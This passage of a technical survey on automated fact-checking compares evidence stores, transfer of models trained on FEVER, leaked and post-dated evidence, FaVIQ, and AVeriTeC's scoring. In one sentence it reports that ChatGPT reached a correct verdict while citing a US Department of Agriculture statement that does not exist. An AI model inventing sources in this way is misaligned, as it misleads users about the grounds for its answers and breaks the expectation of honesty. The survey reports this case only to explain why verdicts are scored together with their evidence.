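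If the collection contains the evidence for a share $c$ of the claims and the search finds it for a share $r$ of those, the verdict model gets the evidence for a share $cr$ of all claims. Better searching raises $r$ but not $c$, which was only 39% in the AVeriTeC collection that Pavlíček and colleagues searched.

### One system with four evidence stores

Stammbach and colleagues used the same system throughout and changed only the evidence source and the claims. BM25 retrieved five documents, a RoBERTa classifier selected the five sentences most likely to be evidence, and a second RoBERTa model, trained on FEVER, predicted the verdict. The evidence sources were 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions, 77 million scientific abstracts, about 2 million *New York Times* articles, and the web. For the web, the system used only the preview snippets of ten Google results. The table shows label accuracy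 in percent.

| Claims | No evidence | Wikipedia | Abstracts | *NY Times* | Google | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2,000) | 38 | 74 | 47 | 55 | 72 | 75 |
| SciFact, scientific claims (300) | 38 | 39 | 60 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| ClimateFEVER (1,381) | 34 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 36 | 47 |
| 2016 US election debates (70) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 26 | 21 |
| Claims from search queries (930) | 14 | 38 | 31 | 36 | 61 | 54 |
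| Fool Me Twice, claims from a game (1,169) | 0 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 40 | 41 |

Switching from Wikipedia to abstracts raised accuracy on SciFact by 21 points without any new training. No source was best on every dataset. Google had the highest average, 47%, but Wikipedia beat it on FEVER and the abstracts beat it on both scientific datasets.

Without evidence, the model nearly always answers NEI, so the scores in the first column are close to the share of NEI claims in each set. The 39% score on SciFact with Wikipedia evidence is therefore hardly better than the score with no evidence. The debate and Fool Me Twice claims have no NEI label, which partly explains their low scores.

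Most errors came from missing evidence. Averaged over the 24 combinations of store and claim set, the system answered NEI for about 62% of the claims whose correct label was supported or refuted. When it chose one of those two labels for such a claim, it was right about 90% of the time.

The debate claims were an exception. With evidence from Google, the system labelled 18 of the 22 true statements "supported", but it also gave that label to 34 of the 48 false ones and refuted none. News pages often repeat what a politician said, and a FEVER-trained model may classify the repetition as support.

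Pooling all four stores gained at most two points over the best single store and lost seven on the search-query claims, so the choice of store still mattered. In one SciFact example, the system correctly refuted a claim about stem-cell transplants when it had only the abstracts. With all four stores, less useful Google results displaced the decisive sentence, and the verdict changed to "not enough information" (NEI).

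### Choosing a store without labels

Someone with a new set of claims usually has no correct verdicts to compare evidence stores with, so Stammbach and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only the claims. The BM25 score of the best-matching document did not predict accuracy (the correlation was −0.05). The scientific abstracts had high BM25 scores for every set of claims, including those they could not settle.

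The sentence classifier's confidence worked better. For each sentence $s$ that the search returns, the classifier estimates the probability $\hat{e}(s,c)$ that it is evidence about claim $c$. The measure takes the highest value for each claim and averages over the set of claims $C$:

$$Q(C,B)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{s\in B(c)}\hat{e}(s,c),$$

where $B(c)$ is the set of sentences retrieved from store $B$. For SciFact, $Q$ was 0.54 with the abstracts, 0.41 with Google, 0.16 with Wikipedia and 0.10 with the *New York Times*, so the rule picks the abstracts, which were indeed the best store. Across all 24 combinations, $Q$ had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy.

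Picking the store with the highest $Q$ for each set gave an average accuracy of 51%, compared with 50% for pooling. The 51% assumes that Wikipedia is picked for FEVER, but the published scores slightly favour Google (0.57 to 0.55), and using Google would lower accuracy on FEVER by two points. Choosing a store separately for each claim did worse on average, partly because it led the system to give verdicts on too many NEI claims.

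$Q$ was highest, at 0.59, for the debate claims with Google, even though the system labeled most false statements there as supported. The measure can show that a store contains text resembling evidence, but not that the text leads to the right verdict.

### Health claims with PubMed, Wikipedia and Google

In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) ran a similar comparison on four sets of health and biomedical claims. The SciFact and PubMedQA claims come from research papers, the HealthFC claims from the public's health questions, and the CoVert claims from Twitter. The evidence came from 6.6 million Wikipedia articles, Google snippets, or 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The system selected ten sentences from ten documents, or used ten snippets in the case of Google, and a model trained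 on general inference data predicted the verdict.

Vladika and Matthes removed all NEI claims and reported F1 for the "supported" label. The PubMed and Wikipedia columns below show results for dense retrieval, which beat BM25 in seven of eight comparisons. The last column shows the score a program would get by calling every claim supported, calculated from the label counts.

| Claims | Gold evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google snippets | Always "supported" |
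|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 82.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA | 77.3 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| CoVert | 83.4 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes describe the scores with retrieved evidence as remarkably close to those with gold evidence. This is much less impressive beside the last column, which neither PubMed nor Wikipedia clearly beats on any of the four sets. F1 for "supported" does not directly measure how well the system recognises false claims. The published precision and recall imply that, of HealthFC's 125 refuted claims, the system recognised about 84 with gold evidence but only about 25 with Wikipedia and 23 with PubMed.

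The system did better with Wikipedia than with PubMed on everyday health claims. Vladika and Matthes think this is because Wikipedia's editors often cite systematic reviews. For the false claim that ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus, the system retrieved a PubMed sentence describing ginkgo as an extract *used* to alleviate tinnitus and other symptoms, and answered "supported". Wikipedia had a sentence reporting that systematic reviews found no evidence of a benefit. The system did better with PubMed on specialised questions, such as whether a class of antibiotics protects against heart attacks, for which it found only a chemical definition on Wikipedia.

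Sometimes the store contains a good source, but the system chooses the wrong sentence from it. For the false claim that vitamin C prevents colds, the system chose a PubMed sentence about how long colds last and how severe they are, not whether vitamin C prevents them. The sentence came from a review by Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical research, as did the correct answer on Wikipedia.

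Google's high scores on SciFact and PubMedQA are misleading because the claims in those datasets derive from sentences in published abstracts, and Google can find the original sentences. Vladika and Matthes also warn that a snippet often gives a website's verdict on the claim instead of evidence, a problem closely related to leaked evidence from fact-checking sites.

More recent models also depend on a suitable source of evidence. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, adding PubMed abstracts raised language models' macro F1 from 11.8% to 50.2% on PubMedQA and from 29.1% to 48.6% on SciFact. On PUBHEALTH, whose claims come largely from news and fact-checking sites, it lowered the score from 25.7% to 22.4%. The language models scored 38.1% overall when they used PubMed only for the datasets where it had helped a separate set of classifiers, compared with 34.3% when they always used it. Those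 datasets were chosen using results from the test claims, so a real system might gain less.

### The same scientific claims in a larger collection

A store can also be on the right subject but much larger than the one a system was built for. SciFact's original store has about 5,000 abstracts. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, took 279 of its claims and enlarged the store to 500,000 abstracts from medicine and biology. A system has to find every abstract that bears on a claim and label each one as supporting or refuting it, so precision and recall count pairs of claims and abstracts. Three of the five systems tested show the range of results:

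| System | Irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in training | Precision, small → large store | Recall, small → large store | F1, small → large store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 | 68.2 → 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 75.8 → 54.7 | 63.5 → 46.5 | 69.1 → 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 | 72.5 → 52.4 |

VerT5erini was not trained to reject irrelevant abstracts, and it found evidence in too many of them. MultiVerS had the most training of this kind and kept its precision, but it missed more of the real evidence.

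Small error rates matter more when the collection of documents is large. Suppose a search returns 50 abstracts for each of the 279 claims, or 13,950 pairs, of which 460 contain evidence. A verdict model that wrongly labels 5% of the other pairs as containing evidence produces about 675 false alarms. Even if it finds all 460 pairs that do contain evidence, its precision is only 41%.

Because annotators could not read 500,000 abstracts for every claim, Wadden and colleagues had them check the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems, which came to 732 different claim-abstract pairs. They found evidence in 251 of these and added them to 209 from the original dataset. Evidence that all four systems missed counts as irrelevant, so a new system can lose points for finding it. For three of the four systems, F1 fell by about 15% when the system's own predictions were left out of the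 set that annotators checked.

*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) enlarged the list from 460 pairs to 1,125 by adding pairs that two models both classified as containing evidence. No human checked the additions, but they suggest that the 2022 annotations missed many such pairs and that the older systems' precision was higher than it appeared.

A larger collection of documents can also make a single verdict inappropriate. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence. For example, most of the evidence refutes the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract indicates a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators also compared the scope of the claim and the evidence in 206 pairs, and found 91 in which the evidence was narrower, broader or otherwise different.

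Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, let two small Gemini models search all of PubMed for evidence on 100 SciFact claims. Submitting the claim itself as a query found a gold abstract for only 6% of the claims that had one. When the models wrote their own short queries, this rose to 19–20%. Both models were then 62% accurate, compared with 86% and 79% with gold abstracts.

The recall figures understate what the searches found, because another paper may settle the same claim. When the models searched for themselves and found no gold abstract, they gave the right verdict on 75% of the supported and refuted claims, using other papers or memory. The NEI labels are also less reliable in this setting, because they mean only that particular abstracts do not settle a claim, and something else in PubMed might.

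Finding the right paper may not be enough to verify a claim if the store contains only the abstract. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks the abstract first and searches passages from the full text when the abstract does not settle the claim.

### FEVER-trained verdict models on other evidence

Changing the evidence store also changes the text the verdict model must judge. In *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023) isolated this effect by supplying the evidence, training RoBERTa on one dataset and testing it on others. The table shows macro F1 for a model trained on FEVER claims with sentence-length evidence.

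| Test claims and evidence | Trained on the test dataset's own training claims | Trained on FEVER | FEVER plus 150 claims from the new dataset | FEVER, NEI claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, sentences | 54.3 | 56.2 | 76.4 | 87.4 |
| SciFact, abstracts | 52.3 | 45.0 | 66.1 | 75.1 |
| ClimateFEVER, sentences | 62.5 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 80.2 |
| PubHealth, journalists' explanations | 72.1 | 21.6 | 40.9 | 58.3 |

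The FEVER-trained model did slightly better on SciFact sentences than a model trained on SciFact, which has only 868 training claims. FEVER's advantage was its size, since the model's score fell to 19.6% when it was trained on just 800 FEVER claims.

The scores rise sharply when NEI claims are left out. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three, but the size of the rise suggests that the model's ability to tell support from refutation transfers, while its boundary for NEI does not. A modest number of new examples helped a lot on SciFact but much less on ClimateFEVER.

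Longer evidence causes the same difficulty even on familiar claims. FEVER's evidence averages 36 tokens when given as sentences and 369 when given as paragraphs. The model trained on sentences scored 55.6% when tested with paragraphs, compared with 85.6% for a model trained on paragraphs. Without the "not enough information" (NEI) claims, the sentence-trained model scored 89.1%.

A newer comparison in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* fits this pattern. A model trained on FEVER and other inference data was right on 74.3% of SciFact claims, all of which were either supported or refuted, and three small language models did about as well. On CliniFact, a set of clinical claims that were mostly NEI, the FEVER-trained model was right on only 27.0%, while the language models were right on 79% to 84%. Much of that failure came from the rule for combining sentences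 described earlier, so the unfamiliar subject doesn't explain all of it.

### How well Wikipedia's own claims are sourced

FEVER treats Wikipedia as the reference, but Wikipedia's own sentences are claims that can also be checked. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined 1,485 articles about people, using GPT-4o-mini to split sentences into single facts and judge whether the evidence supported each one. Facts in an article's introduction needed support from its body, and facts in the body needed support from their cited sources.

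The article body did not support 19.3% of the facts in introductions, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the facts checked in the body. The researchers could not trace 82% of the facts in introductions to an accessible source, because the body sentences that supported those facts had no citation they could follow.

These figures are not error rates for Wikipedia. Introductions often give dates and places of birth that the body does not repeat, and many articles rely on books or paywalled pages, which the study excluded. Editors may also put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover everything in it. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain. In a test on 160 facts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only moderate. Articles on other subjects may differ from biographies.

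A "supported" verdict is correct under FEVER's rules even if the Wikipedia sentence behind it has no source. But the verdict is weaker grounds for believing the claim than it may seem, because the system checks the claim against an article's introduction and relies on Wikipedia's editors for the introduction's accuracy. The same applies to "refuted" verdicts, since a mistaken sentence can refute a true claim. Checking the introduction itself would require the original source, and for most facts in these introductions, the article's citations do not lead to a freely available one.

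## Why benchmark claims differ from real misinformation

FEVER contains the false claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network." An annotator wrote it by altering a statement from Wikipedia, so the fact that refutes it, that Telemundo broadcasts in Spanish, is also in Wikipedia. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim spread that half a million sharks could be killed to make the vaccine. No source had denied this beforehand, because people writing about vaccine production had no reason to address it.

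Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) use these two claims in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* to argue that benchmarks test the wrong situation. A system that searches for contradicting text can refute the first claim. But it would have found nothing against the second until fact-checkers published an article about it, and by then the claim was no longer new.

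### What the claimant relied on

Some real claims have direct counter-evidence, meaning evidence that makes the claim impossible. For example, an interview in which Ron DeSantis is asked about the coronavirus refutes the claim that he "was never asked about coronavirus". For the shark claim, fact-checkers had to work out why anyone believed it. The claim assumed that the vaccines would use squalene, a substance that comes from sharks. Showing that this assumption was false removes the reason for the claim but doesn't directly contradict it.

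Glockner and colleagues argue that a system given only the text of a claim cannot do this. One of their examples is a claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction.

1. The system searches for text that contradicts the claim. It finds a report of a protest against gas extraction.
2. The report does not contradict the claim, because both protests could have happened.
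3. The report refutes the claim only if both describe the same protest. Fact-checkers establish this by tracing the claim to its source, such as the original post or video. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge the *source guarantee*.
4. The system has no such information, and the two texts describe different protests. It could treat them as the same event only if it already knew that the claim described the event wrongly.

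The system therefore has to establish that the claim is false before it can use the evidence that would refute it. It can avoid this circularity if it finds direct counter-evidence or if the claim's context shows where the claim came from.

The argument is strongest for cases like the protest, where nothing in the wording points to the source, and weaker for the sharks. A current language model might well link a claim about sharks and vaccines to squalene, then look up what the vaccines contain. The claimant may not have had squalene in mind, but the answer could still be useful.

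To find out how often fact-checkers need the source, Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles on 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 claims that a text-based system could not handle, such as those about doctored photographs and scam websites. The table shows the main way fact-checkers refuted each of the other 75.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Needs the claimant's source? | Claims | Share |
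|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's reasoning or source did not support it | yes | 35 | 47% |
| It came from an unreliable source, such as satire | yes | 14 | 19% |
| Direct counter-evidence | no | 20 | 27% |
| No trustworthy evidence supported it | no | 5 | 7% |
| Expert statements alone | no | 1 | 1% |

Fact-checkers relied on the claimant's source for 49 of the 75 claims and on direct counter-evidence for 20. With a sample this small, the true share with direct counter-evidence could plausibly be between 18% and 38%. The categories also involve some judgement, although two researchers agreed on nine of ten claims in a pilot. Both websites mainly check claims from English-speaking countries with good public records, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

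Readers often can't tell from a claim alone which group it belongs to. For example, fact-checkers refuted a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate on the grounds that it relied on a ten-year-old document. The wording suggests that official statistics could settle the claim, but no comparable statistics existed.

Direct counter-evidence can also take a lot of work to assemble. Donald Trump claimed that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" until he announced his campaign. Refuting this means finding the date of the announcement and comparing how often people discussed the subject before and after it.

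The labels also differ. The five claims that fact-checkers rejected for lack of support would be NEI under both FEVER's rules and the prompt in *LLMpedia*. A system that follows such rules perfectly will answer NEI to many claims that fact-checkers call false.

### The mix of true and false claims

True claims make up a much smaller share of what fact-checkers review than of the FEVER dataset. Glockner and colleagues collected 20,274 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2021. The proportion of false claims rose after 2016, and by 2021 fewer than 10% were true or mostly true. In FEVER, half of all claims and a third of those in the test set are supported.

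The share of claims that are true affects how far a user can trust a verdict. Suppose a system correctly labels 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If it checks 500 of each, 90% of its "supported" verdicts are right. If it checks 50 true claims and 950 false ones, it labels 45 true claims and 95 false ones "supported", so only 32% of those verdicts are right. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. In the second case, a program that always answered "refuted" would score 95%.

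PolitiFact's journalists choose claims that look doubtful, prominent or harmful, so its mix of true and false claims differs from that of everything people post. A system that scanned all posts would probably process a much larger share of true statements, which would make its "refuted" verdicts less reliable.

### Sixteen datasets

Glockner and colleagues next asked whether any existing dataset could be used to test a system on new misinformation. Such a dataset must contain real-world false claims, enough evidence to justify the verdict, and no leaked evidence. They surveyed 16 datasets, limiting the survey to naturally occurring claims and so excluding FEVER, and found none that met all three conditions.

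| Number of datasets | Examples | False claims | Sufficient evidence? | Free of leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | SciFact, Fool Me Twice, FaVIQ | made for the dataset | yes | not applicable |
| 2 | LIAR-Plus, PolitiHop | real | yes | no |
| 5 | ClimateFEVER, PubHealth, UKP-Snopes | real | no | yes |
| 3 | MultiFC, X-Fact | real | no | no |

The two datasets in the second row use fact-checking articles as evidence, so the evidence includes the fact-checker's reasoning. UKP-Snopes, in the third row, uses only the documents that Snopes quoted. Annotators found that 45.5% of those passages took no position on the claim. Among the rest, more supported the claim than refuted it, although most of the claims were false. This makes sense if an article quotes the claim's source and then explains what is wrong with it, because the quotation without the explanation can appear to support the claim.

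The rating for PubHealth is less certain because nobody had annotated whether its evidence supports or refutes the claims. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) also warned that misinformation datasets may contain misleading correlations and claims that a system cannot feasibly judge. AVeriTeC, released after the 2022 survey, was an attempt to prevent leaks.

### Leaked evidence in MultiFC

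MultiFC contains claims and verdicts from 26 fact-checking organisations, with snippets from Google results as evidence. For a claim that Google Earth had found a woman stranded on a desert island, one snippet from a fact-checking site reads "The Truth: The story is a hoax". Removing fact-checking sites would not keep verdicts out of the evidence, because other pages repeat their findings. A Pinterest snippet about the singer Merle Haggard's estate, for example, refers to "fake news reports".

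Glockner and colleagues searched the evidence for 16,244 false or misleading claims, looking for fact-checkers' web addresses and for telltale words such as "hoax". They found likely leaks for 11,267 claims, or about 69%. They then checked 100 of these claims by hand and found leaked evidence for 97, along with 32 of 100 claims that the search had not flagged. These figures suggest that about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence.

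In the second manual check, only 15 of the 100 claims had independent counter-evidence, and 10 of those 15 also had leaked evidence. For 40 claims, the search had returned text that supported the claim, usually because the text was itself misinformation. Stammbach and colleagues' system had a similar problem when it checked debate claims with Google.

The researchers then tested whether models trained on MultiFC rely on the leaks. They trained BERT to predict the fact-checker's rating from the snippets alone. For claims with both leaked and other snippets, they gave the model one kind at a time. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model given only the claim and a baseline that always chooses the most common label.

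| Input | PolitiFact (2,103 claims, six labels) | Snopes (481 claims, five labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked snippets | 57.6% | 71.9% |
| Other snippets | 25.8% | 60.5% |
| Claim only | 28.8% | 70.4% |
| Most common label | 19.9% | 73.4% |

On PolitiFact claims, accuracy fell by more than half once the leaks were removed, to slightly below the claim-only score. A model that never sees the claim cannot check it, so its 57.6% score mostly reflects signs of the fact-checker's verdict. The Snopes results show little, because always answering "false" scores higher than any of the models.

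The test shows that these models depended on leaks, but it doesn't show that the snippets without leaks were useless. The models were trained on both kinds, so their training did little to teach them to use the snippets without leaks, which are harder to use. A model trained only on those snippets might have used them better.

Evidence continued to leak labels in later work. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a set of 3,000 PolitiFact claims whose evidence sometimes contains the label itself. One remedy is to filter the evidence before it reaches the verdict model. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) trains a classifier to sort snippets into credible text, unreliable text and text from fact-checks.

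### Evidence from after the claim

A page can give a system an unfair advantage without mentioning a fact-check. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts making this claim. It allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea of a laboratory origin had begun to attract serious attention. A system that reads pages from 2021 has information that fact-checkers did not have in 2020.

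Researchers disagree on whether evidence published after a claim counts as leakage. *RAEGNet* (2026) removes pages that give a verdict on the claim but keeps independent facts published later, because its task is to check news after the event. Keeping those facts is reasonable for a system that checks old claims, but it overstates how well the system would have done when the claim first appeared.

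Lu and Setiawan tested a Qwen3-14B model on 2,513 AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted. The model was right on 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence dated no later than the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. For 54% of the claims, they found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. Moving from the date-limited evidence to all the evidence raised accuracy by 9.0 points on these claims and by 3.1 points on the others.

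The 54% is an upper limit on how often the dataset lacked earlier evidence, because about 60% of the pieces of evidence had no recoverable publication date and some of those may be older than the claim. Earlier evidence is also not necessarily counter-evidence, so the figure is not a direct test of the estimate by Glockner and colleagues. On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, later evidence made almost no difference, because the dataset contains little of it.

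A search limited to pages from before a certain date can still return later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. For 41% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter revealed the answer, partly because websites update old pages.

A model's training data can also give it hindsight. Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in AVeriTeC claims with placeholders and gave the model no evidence. The share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model also rejected more false claims. GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, showed no such drop. The newer model had apparently learned the outcomes of many of the events in training, so a clean evidence store alone does not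 make an old claim a fair test.

### FaVIQ's more natural claims

In *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2022) tried to make benchmark claims more like the mistakes people really make. They started from questions people had typed into Google, many of which are ambiguous. "When was the first 'Fast and Furious' created?" could refer to the filming, which ended in 2000, or to the release in 2001. Swapping the two answers gives the false claim that the film "was filmed in 2001". They produced more claims from unambiguous questions using a question-answering system's wrong answers, bringing the total to 188,000.

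FaVIQ's false claims are more plausible than FEVER's. In a sample of 30 refuted claims from each dataset, 60% of FaVIQ's confused two closely related things. In FEVER's sample, 30% used an explicit negation, and another 20% were errors with no apparent cause, such as "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch."

The wording of FaVIQ claims from ambiguous questions also provides fewer clues about whether they are true than the wording of FEVER claims. Without evidence, the language model BART scored 79% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims, but only 51% on these FaVIQ claims. With passages retrieved by DPR, it scored 90% and 65%, respectively.

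Park and colleagues then tested whether training on FaVIQ helps models verify the Snopes claims in UKP-Snopes and the scientific claims in SciFact. They counted NEI (not enough information) as refuted.

| Training data | Snopes | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common label) | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| FEVER, including NEI claims | 63.4% | 73.0% |
| FaVIQ | 68.2% | 74.7% |
| The test dataset's own training claims | 80.6% | 62.0% |
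| FEVER with NEI, then the dataset's own claims | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| FaVIQ, then the dataset's own claims | 82.2% | 79.3% |

Training on FaVIQ gave better results than training on FEVER in every comparison, but most of its advantage on Snopes disappeared once the model had also trained on Snopes claims. A model trained only on FEVER barely beat always predicting the most common label on Snopes, so its high score on FEVER was a poor guide to its performance on professionally checked claims.

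The Snopes test supplied passages that Snopes had quoted, so it did not test whether a system could find evidence. FaVIQ also leaves the main problem unsolved, because its claims come from questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, so the evidence against a false claim already exists. Its claims resemble real confusion more than FEVER's do, but they do not resemble the shark rumour.

### Direct counter-evidence and recurring claims

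One reply to Glockner and colleagues is that many false claims do have direct counter-evidence. In their own sample, about a quarter of the claims that a text-based system could handle had such evidence, and a tool that refuted even some of those would save fact-checkers work.

Another reply is that the same misinformation recurs, so once someone has checked a claim, a system can look up the result. *Attacks by Content* (2025) calls this a highly effective strategy in practice, but notes that researchers treat it as "cheating" because the fact-check may not exist when a claim first appears. Glockner and colleagues also consider existing fact-checks valuable against claims that have already been checked.

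Systems are good at finding existing fact-checks. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers had already examined. The best system put a matching claim in its top ten for 96% of posts when both were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. The figures for BM25 were 81% and 60%. Every post in the test had a match, so the contest did not measure how often a match exists or whether a system can detect that there is none.

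*Lost in translation* (2025) found that about 10% of claims in a collection of 264,487 fact-checks had been checked more than once. This figure probably understates the value of matching claims to existing fact-checks, since thousands of posts can repeat a claim that fact-checkers examined only once. But claims change as they spread, which makes them harder to match. An old verdict can also become wrong. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out that a claim about infection rates may be false today and correct next week.

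Matching usually comes too late to stop a claim's initial spread. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in an earlier version of *Lost in translation* that a claim may already have spread and done harm before anyone investigates it. The 2021 survey cites research finding that over half the spread of some viral claims happened within ten minutes of posting.

These replies show that automated checking can be useful against misinformation, but they do not answer the criticism of the benchmarks. Accuracy on FEVER's refuted claims does not predict accuracy on new false claims, because FEVER's refuted claims always have counter-evidence and new false claims may have none. Finding an existing fact-check is useful and should be tested separately. If a system does this unnoticed in a verification test, its score does not measure how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked.

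For new claims without counter-evidence, some researchers now try to find the source instead. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) includes a task in which systems identify the scientific paper that a post mentions but doesn't link to. A fact-checker can then see whether the post describes the paper correctly. For the 2025 version of this task, *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Schofield, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for BM25. The score for each post is one divided by the correct paper's rank, or zero if the paper is ranked below fifth, and these scores are averaged. For the next step, *Missci* (2024) collects false claims that misrepresent a scientific paper, and its annotators wrote out the faulty reasoning that leads from the paper to each claim.

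In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of common persuasion strategies instead of evidence, with a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. The model then rated claims about events after its training data ended. With this briefing, its chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 68% to just over 81%. However, another language model had written all the false claims, and the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so differences in style may have helped the model tell them apart. In an experiment with people, the same briefing did not significantly improve their average ability to tell true claims from false ones.

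## How well systems check real political and web claims

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built *AVeriTeC*, a benchmark of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined, to try to fix the faults that Glockner and colleagues had found in earlier datasets, such as insufficient or leaked evidence. Since then, researchers have held three public contests on AVeriTeC and a related dataset, and others have tested chatbots on thousands of claims from PolitiFact.

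### How AVeriTeC collects claims and evidence

AVeriTeC includes a claim by the US politician Morgan Griffith, made in November 2020, that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence consists of three questions with answers from the web. According to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Annotators produced the dataset's evidence in four steps.

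1. One annotator reads a fact-checking article, extracts its central claim and adds any missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, does not identify the country.
2. A second annotator turns the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answers them from web pages and gives a provisional verdict.
3. A third annotator, who sees the claim and the answers but not the article, gives a verdict and writes a justification.
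4. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If the new verdicts also differ, the claim is dropped.

The third step tests whether the evidence is sufficient without the article.

AVeriTeC labels claims as supported, refuted, "not enough evidence" (its name for NEI) or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that, like Griffith's, are technically true but leave out important context. In the original test set, 62.0% of claims are refuted, 25.5% supported, 6.3% conflicting and 6.2% NEI. When new annotators re-annotated 100 claims, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503, well below FEVER's 0.6841.

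To prevent leaks, annotators could not cite the fact-checking article itself, and their search tool showed only pages dated before the claim. The claims are also split by date, with the training claims earliest and the test claims latest. Later pages could still appear in the search results, because Google sometimes misdates pages and because annotators who could not date a claim used the date of the fact-checking article, which may have been published days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

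### Scoring the evidence and the verdict together

Like the FEVER score, the *AVeriTeC score* gives credit for a correct verdict only if the system also returned adequate evidence. FEVER's scoring program can look for exact sentences, but on the web the same fact appears on many pages in different words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore measured how similar the system's question-answer pairs are to the set of gold pairs, $Y$:

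$$u = \frac{1}{|Y|}\,\max_{m}\,\sum_{y\in Y} f\big(m(y),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is METEOR, which measures word overlap between two texts, and $m(y)$ is the system's pair that the scoring program matches with the gold pair $y$. The program uses each of the system's pairs at most once and chooses the matching with the highest total score.

Suppose there are two gold pairs, A and B, and the system returns two pairs. The first has a similarity of 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B, and the second has 0.3 to A and 0.1 to B. Matching the first with A and the second with B gives a total of 0.6. The opposite matching gives a higher total, 0.7, so $u$ is 0.7/2 = 0.35. This is above the threshold of 0.25, so the system earns a point if its verdict is also right.

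The requirement matters because a model can reach the right verdict while inventing the evidence. ChatGPT correctly labelled a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens as supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

Word overlap is a poor test of evidence. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one annotator recorded that the country ranked ninth of 53 in Africa, and another that the average person drank 7.1 litres. Both facts are useful, but they share few words. When two sets of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their evidence had an average similarity of only 0.22, so the test would often reject evidence found by people too.

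### The baseline with gold and retrieved evidence

The 2023 baseline searches Google using the claim and questions that a language model generates, keeps three pieces of evidence, and passes them to a fine-tuned BERT model. The table shows its F1 score for each label and its AVeriTeC score under three conditions, and results for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answering from memory.

| Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting | NEI | Macro F1 | AVeriTeC score |
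|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Retrieved | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Gold | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| None (ChatGPT) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The paper prints a macro F1 of 0.23 for retrieved evidence, but its four label scores average 0.34.

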